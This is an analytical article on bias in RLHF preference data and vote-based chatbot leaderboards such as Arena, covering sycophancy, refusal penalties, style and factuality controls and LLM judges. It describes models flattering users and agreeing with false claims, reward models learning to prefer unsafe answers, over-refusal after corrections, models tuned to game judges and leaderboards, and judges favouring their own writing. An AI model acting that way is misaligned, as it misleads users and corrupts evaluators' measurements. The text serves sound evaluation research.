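*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a different source of bias among raters. It describes its account as consistent with that of Shapira and colleagues, but its argument is also theoretical, so it adds no evidence about how large the effect is.

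In the best-known commercial case, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. As Shapira and colleagues summarise OpenAI's account, post-training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. A thumbs-up is one such signal, because users give it before they find out whether the advice was good. In the Anthropic study of Claude conversations, users gave a thumbs-up unusually often to conversations that risked disempowering them.

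The GPT-4o case suggests that a change late in training can make a commercial model noticeably more sycophantic. But the evidence is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, which doesn't separate the effect of user feedback from that of the other changes.

### Evidence that sycophancy starts earlier

If votes were the main cause of sycophancy, it should be low before preference training and rise sharply during it. Yang and colleagues tested this on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). All three were pre-trained on large amounts of text, then instruction-tuned on example conversations, then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

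The researchers used three tests. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, the second how often it shares a user's stated opinion, and the third how often it flatters or protects the user when giving advice.

| Test | Model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 53.4% | 48.0% | −5.4 |
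| | OLMo 3 | 60.5% | 63.8% | +3.3 |
| | Tülu 3 | 50.9% | 45.1% | −5.8 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 91.8% | 91.8% | 0.0 |
| | OLMo 3 | 79.6% | 81.8% | +2.2 |
| | Tülu 3 | 84.8% | 92.0% | +7.2 |
| Flatters or protects the user | SmolLM3 | 76.6% | 74.2% | −2.4 |
| | OLMo 3 | 83.9% | 87.9% | +4.0 |
| | Tülu 3 | 74.5% | 73.7% | −0.8 |

In all nine cases, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was about +0.3 points.

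This is strong evidence that preference training didn't create most of the sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence that the preference data had no effect, because a small rise in percentage near the top of a scale can be a large change in odds. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% on opinions doubles the odds that it agrees, which in the earlier example would take a model from 20% agreeable to about 33%. A model that ignored the user's opinion would still share it about half the time on this test, so the neutral score is 50%. Measured from there, 83% of Tülu 3's excess agreement was present before preference training, compared with the 92% found by dividing the raw scores.

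Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy in each model, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Instruction data and preference data activated it to a similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples. They conclude that instruction tuning exposes models to more sycophancy than preference tuning does.

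But in preference training, a model learns from the difference between the two responses in a pair, so exposure isn't the best measure of what it learns from the data. In all three families, the preferred responses activated the sycophancy pattern more strongly than the rejected ones. The preference data therefore leaned towards sycophancy, even though the models' scores often didn't rise.

### What small open models can tell us about commercial ones

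The results from SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 show that a chatbot can become sycophantic without preference training, and that preference training doesn't necessarily increase sycophancy. So if a commercial model is sycophantic, training on votes may not be the cause.

Results from these open models can't show how much votes contribute to a particular commercial model. A company may train a much larger model, optimise harder against its reward model, and use feedback from its own users. Developers also often use AI models to label preference pairs, and if the pairs for these open models were labelled that way, the results provide little evidence about human votes.

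Human preferences could also have influenced the open models by another route. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the instruction data came from commercial models, which had already been through preference training. If those models had learned from votes to flatter people, the open models may have copied the habit during instruction tuning.

The developer of a commercial model could settle this by training two copies of the same starting model, one on the votes as they are and one on votes with the preference for unwarranted agreement removed, while keeping everything else the same. Only the developer has the data and training methods needed to run this experiment.

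### Replacing voters with a rubric

A developer who distrusts votes could have an LLM judge score responses against a written rubric instead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a rubric can also lead the judge to favour sycophantic responses. They searched for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to have this effect. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite.

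The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some rubrics rewarded it. Under the one for social harmony, the judge had to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers used each rubric to train a copy of Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.88% with the rubrics that emphasised a value and 36.93% with those that emphasised its opposite. With a neutral judge it was 37.89%, so emphasising a value added only about 2 percentage points.

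The gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further. But the researchers had chosen the values because they expected this result. When they picked 20 values at random, some of the gaps were reversed. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can cause sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Audit the data first

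Before changing any votes, a developer should check whether they contain the suspected bias by estimating how much weight voters give each attribute. For agreement, this also means separating valid claims from invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend breaking the votes down by the validity of the claim, its subject and how open the user is to disagreement, then reweighting the data if voters reward agreement where they should reward correction.

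Bharadwaj and colleagues show what can go wrong without an audit. They tried to reduce five biases in reward models by adding new training pairs. In each pair, the losing response was the original loser, rewritten to exaggerate the bias. Across the five biases, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test barely changed. For sycophancy, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models already favoured sycophantic responses less often than people did, so training them against sycophancy moved them further from people's preferences.

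Counting wins can also mislead, because agreeing responses can win most votes and still have a lower average reward than the alternatives. Suppose they win 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth because the agreement is absurd. They win 54% of votes overall, yet the average reward gap is about −0.1, because a reward model that fits these votes gives the absurd response a very low score. Estimating the average gap from votes alone would take many votes on each pair, and most datasets have only one.

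The reward model is therefore worth auditing as well as the votes. A developer can write some responses that agree with known false claims and others that correct them, then compare the reward model's scores for each group, as Shapira and colleagues did. The developer should compare the highest scores as well as the averages, because the highest scores matter most under strong optimisation.

An audit takes time and money, particularly if people have to check the claims. It also depends on accurate labels. If the labeller marks true claims as false, the developer may train the model to dispute things that users have got right, which Arena voters strongly dislike.

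### Relabel or remove votes

If the audit finds votes that the model shouldn't learn from, the developer can remove or reverse them. Suppose that in 100 pairs where the user is wrong, the agreeing response wins 60. Removing 20 of those wins at random leaves 40 on each side, so the reward gap falls from 0.41 to zero and the reward model scores both responses equally. Reversing the same 20 instead gives the correcting response 60 wins, and the gap becomes −0.41. Reversing a vote has a larger effect than removing it, but it adds a choice to the data that nobody made.

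Arena voters penalise refusals heavily. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena data and tested it on RewardBench 2, where it had to pick the best of several responses. On the safety questions, it was right only 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. The researchers then reversed up to 1,000 votes against refusals, choosing those in which their measure of refusals was strongest. Accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other skills such as maths and following instructions.

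These few changes could have such a large effect because the researchers chose the pairs where one response most clearly refused and the other didn't. But the corrected reward model still picked the wrong response on more than half of the safety questions. The result also covers only the reward model's scores, and doesn't show how a chatbot trained with that model would behave.

The main risk is that the chatbot would refuse too much, which tests of maths and following instructions wouldn't reveal. Some of the reversed votes may also have been reasonable, since the published examples are requests for fiction. Reversing such votes teaches the reward model that users who asked for a story wanted a refusal. To limit this, reviewers could read the winning response and reverse the vote only if that response would help someone cause harm.

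Adding pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, overrides fewer of the voters' choices. They keep the response that won the original vote as the winner and add flattery to the losing one. This assumes that the voter wouldn't have preferred the flattering version, which may be false for a user who wanted reassurance.

### Avoid mixing datasets that disagree

Developers often combine several preference datasets to get more votes. If the datasets disagree, the reward model may learn a compromise nobody wanted. Suppose refusals win 35% of their pairs in one dataset and 57% in another. They win 46% in an equal mix of the two, but 40.5% if the mix has three pairs from the first dataset for every one from the second. How the model scores refusals would then depend on how many votes each dataset happened to contain.

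The conflict matters less if the prompts differ enough for the reward model to tell the cases apart. It could then learn to favour refusing violent requests and answering harmless ones. The danger is greatest when similar prompts come with opposite preferences. Movva and colleagues argue that such conflicts could cancel out or have unexpected effects, but they didn't compare models trained on mixed datasets with models trained on separate ones.

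A developer can check for conflicts by estimating the same attribute weights in each dataset before combining the datasets. If the weights have opposite signs on similar prompts, the simplest fix is to leave out the dataset least like the intended use. But this leaves fewer votes, from a narrower range of people. For example, leaving out Arena would remove most of the real user conversations, and leaving out HH-RLHF would remove many of the votes in favour of refusing violent requests.

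When users differ in taste, the developer can keep both preferences and apply each to the users who hold it. Movva and colleagues adjusted a model of Community Alignment votes to each annotator's preference for paragraphs or lists. With 16 conversations per person, the model's score for predicting new votes improved by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but format is safe to personalise.

Personalising a chatbot can make it more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before the question, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

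### Give correctness its own signal

Voters often can't tell whether an answer is right, so no amount of relabelling by attribute will turn their votes into a reliable measure of accuracy. A developer can instead reward correctness separately:

total reward = reward from votes + w × correctness

In the earlier example, agreeing earned 0.36 more than not agreeing. Suppose this gap also applies when the user is wrong, and that correctness is 1 for a response that corrects the user and 0 for one that agrees. A weight w of 0.36 on correctness then cancels the preference for agreement. With a weight of 1 and a penalty strength of 1, the share of agreeing responses falls from 20% to 12%.

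Similarly, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty when a response agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the example, this penalty is again 0.36, and agreement stays at 20%. The penalty changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible, so it should preserve most of what the model learns from the votes. It also leaves all the sycophancy the model had before this training, which may be most of the total if the findings from the three open models apply more widely.

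The researchers haven't tested their minimal penalty on a model, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. The penalty is hard to apply in practice because it requires a detector that recognises both that the claim is false and that the response agrees with it. If the detector misses implied agreement, training may teach the model to agree by implication.

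Correctness is easy to reward in maths and coding because programs can check the answers, but this won't necessarily reduce a model's agreement with users' opinions. After its preference training, OLMo 3 was trained further on tasks with checkable answers, and it then agreed with users' opinions 93.5% of the time, up from 81.8%. Such tasks don't teach a model when to disagree about politics or philosophy. Rewarding correctness is also of little use on moral and personal questions, where Arena voters' preference for agreement seems strongest.

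For facts that no program can check, the developer can pay people to compare answers with sources, preferably people who didn't write the prompts. Shapira and colleagues suggest that votes reward sycophancy more when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, because that person may believe a mistake in the prompt. Nobody has tested this yet. An independent judge knows less about what the user wanted, though, so the user's vote is still the better guide to tone and usefulness.

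### When to overrule a voter

Each of these corrections lets the developer decide which preferences count. The case for correcting a vote is strongest when the voter has made a factual mistake, because most people wouldn't want a chatbot to repeat it. A developer can check this by showing a sample of voters the evidence and asking them to vote again. If they change their minds, the correction matches their preferences better than their original votes did.

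A user who votes against a justified refusal, such as a refusal to help read someone else's messages, may still want that help after hearing the reasons against it. A developer who overrides that vote is putting other people's interests above the user's wishes, and should say so instead of describing the vote as an error. Votes on contested moral and political questions often can't be checked against facts. Reversing them would replace the users' values with the developer's, so it is safer to leave them out or to collect new votes on responses that present several views.

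A developer can also measure how much each correction departs from what users chose. Before changing anything, they set aside a random tenth of the votes. They then train one reward model on the remaining original data and another on the corrected data, and compare how well each predicts the votes they set aside. Suppose the first model predicts 70% of them and the second 66%. The correction worked as intended if the 4-point drop comes from pairs where the user was wrong or the winning response was dangerous. If the drop comes from harmless jokes and stories, the developer has overruled users for no good reason and should restore the original votes on those pairs.

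## Ranking models by votes: what the score measures and how to correct it

A leaderboard turns thousands of votes into one score per model. Accuracy, length, tone, refusals and agreement all affect that score, and a reader can't tell from it which of them led people to vote for a model.

### From votes to a score

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for predicting the winner when two competitors meet:

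Pr(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

Each β is a model's strength, and σ is the same sigmoid function as in the regressions on attributes. Fitting the formula means finding the strengths that best predict all the votes. Two models' scores can be compared even if the models were never paired with each other, as long as both were paired with some of the same other models.

Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. On the standard Elo scale, a model that leads another by D points should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their battles.

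| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". The case for this is that people use chatbots to get something they want, and a model can pass many separate tests of skill and still give answers nobody likes. This is persuasive when users can judge the answers, but weaker when they can't, such as when a chatbot invents a book title or gives advice they haven't acted on yet.

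An attribute affects the score only in battles where the two models differ on it. Suppose two models are evenly matched except for one habit, which matters in a share s of battles. If the model with the habit wins those battles with probability w, its overall win rate is 0.5 + s(w − 0.5). The values of w in the table come from earlier sections. The values of s for refusals and errors are invented, and the value for agreement is based on the assumptions that a quarter of prompts contain a claim and that the responses differ in agreement on about half of those.

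| Habit | Share of battles (s) | Win rate in those battles (w) | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses on ethical grounds when the rival answers | 5% | 14% | −13 points |
| Agrees more with users who make a claim | 12% | 59% | +8 points |
| Makes fewer severe errors | 20% | 63% | +18 points |

The penalty for refusing is probably underestimated, because both models refused in some of the comparisons behind the 14%. Agreeing has only a small effect, even though this model is the more agreeable one whenever the two differ, so a high score is almost no evidence about whether a model is sycophantic.

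### Controlling for length and formatting

Style control, which LMSYS introduced in August 2024, tries to separate how a model writes from what it writes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) describes the method, which expands the Bradley-Terry formula to include the differences between the two responses in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold phrases.

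Pr(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is a difference in style, and each γ is the weight voters give it. For length, the researchers divide the difference by the combined length of both answers. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

The regression can separate γ from β because a model's answer is longer than its rival's in some battles and shorter in others. If models win more often when their answers are longer, the regression gives length a positive weight. Each β then estimates how the model would do against a rival whose answers had the same length and formatting.

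In the corrected ranking, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four.

Style control can also remove credit that a model deserves. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of an answer that sets out its reasoning step by step, which may make it both longer and better. If the regression attributes some of the resulting wins to length, the model loses part of the credit for its reasoning. The researchers planned randomised trials because it's impossible to tell from the votes alone whether length caused the wins.

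### Controlling for tone

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added each response's emoji count and tone. A Gemini model rated the tone on five levels, from very negative to very positive. The table shows most of the resulting weights and their equivalents in Elo points.

| Difference in style | Coefficient | Points per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | +41 |
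| Headers | 0.0290 | +5 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | +5 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | +3 |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −1 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −4 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −7 |

If one model leads another by 50 points and its answers are one unit longer on average, length accounts for about 41 of those points.

Tone seems to matter much less, but the coefficients may understate its effect. If they are measured per standard deviation, as is usual, a rare tone has a small coefficient even when it loses a response many votes. For example, if only one of the two responses is negative in 4% of battles, the standard deviation is 0.2, so switching from another tone to a negative one is a change of five standard deviations and lowers the score by about 37 points.

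The raw win rates also suggest a strong preference for positive responses. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures don't control for other differences between responses, and cheerful responses may also be more helpful. Very negative responses beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues attribute to users who ask a chatbot to roast them.

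With tone and style both controlled, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

An adjustment for tone may also affect how the score treats corrections and refusals. The Gemini model had instructions to label a response as negative if its tone was "slightly dismissive" or "mildly critical", and to ignore the subject matter. A response that tells a user they are wrong could still easily get this label. The adjustment would then give models back some of the votes they lost by correcting people, along with votes they lost by being rude. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

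### What Arena adjusted for in 2026

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* covers July 2025 to late October 2026. Most of the changes to the method concern which votes count and how much. Arena limits repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and drops conversations where the user tries to make a model reveal its name. It also drops votes from people whose choices look arbitrary and gives less weight to pairings that come up often.

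In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from battles that begin partway through an ordinary chat. These votes favoured the model on the left and any model from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. In August 2025, it had made the plain formula the default again for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there.

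The changelog has no entry about refusals or agreement, but it is incomplete, since it also omits the one adjustment that covers errors.

Arena launched that adjustment in July 2026 as an optional setting called factuality. A system extracts factual claims from the responses in a random sample of battles, and search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The response with the higher average probability wins the battle on factuality. Arena then fits one set of scores to the factuality results and the votes, weighting them 25% and 75%.

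For two models, the calculation is roughly an average. If model A wins 55% of the votes against model B but only 35% on factuality, its combined win rate is 50%, and its 35-point lead in the score disappears.

Arena found that 87% of the claims it checked on its text leaderboard were true. With five claims per response, about half of all responses would contain a false claim if errors were independent. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to occur together. Factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with vote scores, which supports the earlier finding that voters miss many errors.

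The method scores admissions of ignorance more favorably than voters do, because a response that makes no checkable claims can't lose on factuality. If only the other response makes checkable claims, the two tie when those claims are true, and the other response loses when they are false.

But a 25% weight on factuality may be too low to remove the advantage of guessing. In the earlier example, a guess with a 20% chance of being right won 79% of the votes against a reply that admitted ignorance. On factuality, the guess would tie when right and lose when wrong, which averages 10% if a tie counts as half a win. Its combined score would still be 62%, and admitting ignorance would score higher only if the weight on factuality were above 42%.

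Arena could raise the weight, but its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* gives good reasons for caution. The checking is more pedantic than most users would be, and a response with a lot of useful information and a few mistakes can be better than a flawless one that says very little.

### Why errors, refusals and agreement aren't like length

Style control removes an attribute's effect from the score. This is reasonable for length because a long answer and a short one can be equally good. Removing the effect of errors would mean comparing models as if they were equally accurate, so the more accurate model would get no credit for making fewer errors. The factuality setting therefore instead makes errors count for more.

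Neither correcting scores for refusals nor penalizing refusals works in every case. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang mention that style control could include words associated with refusing. In the example of the model that refuses 5% of prompts, this would restore the 13 points it lost, whether it had refused to help a burglar or to write a harmless joke. A penalty would lower the score equally for both refusals.

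Adjusting for agreement has the same problem. If the adjustment ignored whether the user was right, it would remove both votes for flattery and votes against needless corrections from the score.

Before correcting the score, someone therefore has to decide which refusals and agreements were warranted. People will disagree about some of those decisions, so it is better to publish separate results than to combine them into one corrected ranking. A reader who thinks a model should refuse more can then see how many votes that would lose.

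### Raising a score by matching the judge's tastes

If a score reflects the judge's tastes, a developer may be able to raise it without making the model more capable. When Li and colleagues told four models to display the attributes a judge liked most or least, two of the judges were LLMs. For these two, they used all 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares each of a model's answers with one that GPT-4-Turbo wrote in advance.

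| Judge | Change in win rate with most-liked attributes (points) | Change in win rate with least-liked attributes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +12.88 to +31.94 | −3.20 to +2.04 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | −0.57 to +2.76 | −27.92 to −0.42 |
| People (two of the authors) | 0 to +3.75 | −20.00 to −2.50 |

The largest gain came from instructing GPT-4-Turbo to write according to GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences. With no other change, its answers beat its ordinary ones 81.94% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 260 Elo points.

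Training a model on a judge's estimated preferences also raised its win rate with that judge. The researchers used their estimate of GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences to label about 4,000 pairs, then trained a small model, Alpaca-7B, on them. Its win rate with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge rose from 6.52% to 17.34%. When they did the same for GPT-4-Turbo, the win rate with that judge rose only from 3.08% to 4.10%.

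The gains from manipulation with human judges were small enough to be chance, although Li and colleagues conclude that it remains effective. The experiment also doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate, because 80 prompts are too few to reliably detect a rise from 35% to 38.75%, the largest in the test. If real, that rise would be worth about 28 points on the Elo scale, which could change a model's rank.

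### Tuning a model for the leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 showed that a developer might tune a model for voters in practice. Arena said the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its site was a customised model, optimised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement quoted on the blog of Willison, a software developer, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review and promised to add Meta's public version of the model to the site.

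The experimental version fell in the ranking after controlling for tone and style, which suggests that it won some of its votes because of the way it wrote. But the users who voted for it may really have liked it. The problem for readers of the leaderboard was that the model they could download was not the one that had been scored.

A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised Arena more broadly. It argued, among other things, that some companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score, and that access to Arena's data helped them tune models to its voters.

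Arena replied that testing many versions has little effect. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come in. A rough check gives a similar figure. If 50 identical versions each had 3,000 votes against evenly matched rivals, chance alone should put the luckiest about 14 points above its true score.

This addresses the worry about luck but not the one about tuning, because if a version wins by being longer, more cheerful or more agreeable, fresh votes will confirm its lead. Arena also argued that any sizeable gain must come from real improvements to the model. That is true only if whatever wins votes counts as an improvement, which is the point in dispute.

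Arena's other objection is stronger. The critics reported that training on Arena data improved performance by 112%, but they measured this on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an LLM judge. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo show that a large gain with an LLM judge can shrink to almost nothing with people, so the experiment doesn't show how much training on Arena data would help with Arena's voters.

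Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions of a model before release and gives them conversation data from those tests. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its public release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical. Arena marks a score from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. These rules address scores raised by luck and models swapped at release, but a developer can still tune a public model to please voters.

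### Would LLM judges do better?

Some LLM judges penalise severe errors more than people do, so they could help correct human votes, but they are also more tolerant of refusals. Wedgwood and colleagues compared human votes with the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on pairs from Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment. Fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request raised a response's win rate by about 6 points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. For requests that were only potentially sensitive, Claude differed from people by about 4 points, and the other two by less.

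These gaps are small compared with the 31-point penalty for refusing that Movva and colleagues found on Arena. Replacing people with these judges would probably reduce that penalty without removing it.

LLM judges can be much more biased toward agreement than people are. On the opinion questions that Bharadwaj and colleagues generated, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. On these questions, a model that always gave the sycophantic answer would gain roughly 190 to 300 points with these judges and none with people.

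This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-4-Turbo favored corrections over every other attribute when a prompt contained a mistake or bias. The difference may come from the prompts, since a judge can identify a wrong date as an error, but whether modern art is lazy is a matter of opinion. The studies also used different models, so developers should test the particular judge they plan to use.

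LLM judges also favour their own writing. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. In a comparison by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did, though part of that gap probably reflects differences in how GPT-5.1 and people judge responses to harmful requests.

Agreement with human voters also varies by subject. GPT-5.1's choices matched theirs on about 70% of the general pairs, but only about 30% of pairs from Reddit forums on academic and legal questions. Random guessing would give 50%, so either the model's preferences there are nearly opposite to the voters' or there is a problem with the labels.

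A reward model trained to imitate voters wouldn't correct their mistakes. Arena's AutoEval system uses a reward model instead of human votes to estimate a model's score. The closer that estimate is to the human score, the more faithfully it will reproduce voters' oversights.

LLM judges are therefore most useful for narrow tasks where someone can check their work, such as marking whether a response refused or comparing a claim with a source. If a developer also wants the judges' overall preferences, reporting them beside the human votes is better than averaging the two, because an average could hide cases where people find a model inaccurate but an LLM judge rates it highly for its charm.

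### How to read a vote-based ranking

Someone choosing a model, or publishing a ranking of their own, can work through these steps:

1. Check which version has the score. The reasoning setting and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) can differ from those in the product. If the score is preliminary, wait for more votes.

2. Convert the lead into a win rate and compare it with the margin of error. With 1,000 votes, the minimum for Arena's leaderboard, the margin is roughly 22 points either way. In one case that Arena discussed, the same model entered twice and scored 1069 and 1054.

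3. Compare the rankings with and without style control, then with factuality turned on. A model that falls under style control probably owes some of its votes to length or formatting. A model that falls when factuality counts makes more false claims than its popularity would suggest.

4. Find the category closest to the intended use. About 19% of the votes that Chiang and colleagues counted were on coding. If model A wins 60% of coding battles against model B but only 45% of the rest, B leads overall by about 15 points, yet A is the better choice for programmers.

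5. With access to the votes, inspect the battles where they are least reliable or affect other people. These include questions the voter couldn't check, requests that could harm someone, and messages in which the user makes a false claim or describes a personal conflict. Such subsets are often small. If 5% of 1,000 votes fall into one, the margin of error is nearly 100 points, so it may take new votes on purpose-written prompts to learn anything.

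6. Report other results beside the score. The most useful are the share of "both are bad" votes, refusal rates on matched harmless and harmful requests, and how often the model agrees with known false claims. It also helps to report how often it guesses when it should say that it doesn't know.

A lead of 50 points means that voters are expected to prefer the higher-ranked model's answers about 57% of the time. The score doesn't measure how many of the winning answers were true, whether the model earned votes by helping with things it should have refused, or whether users were still glad of the advice after following it.
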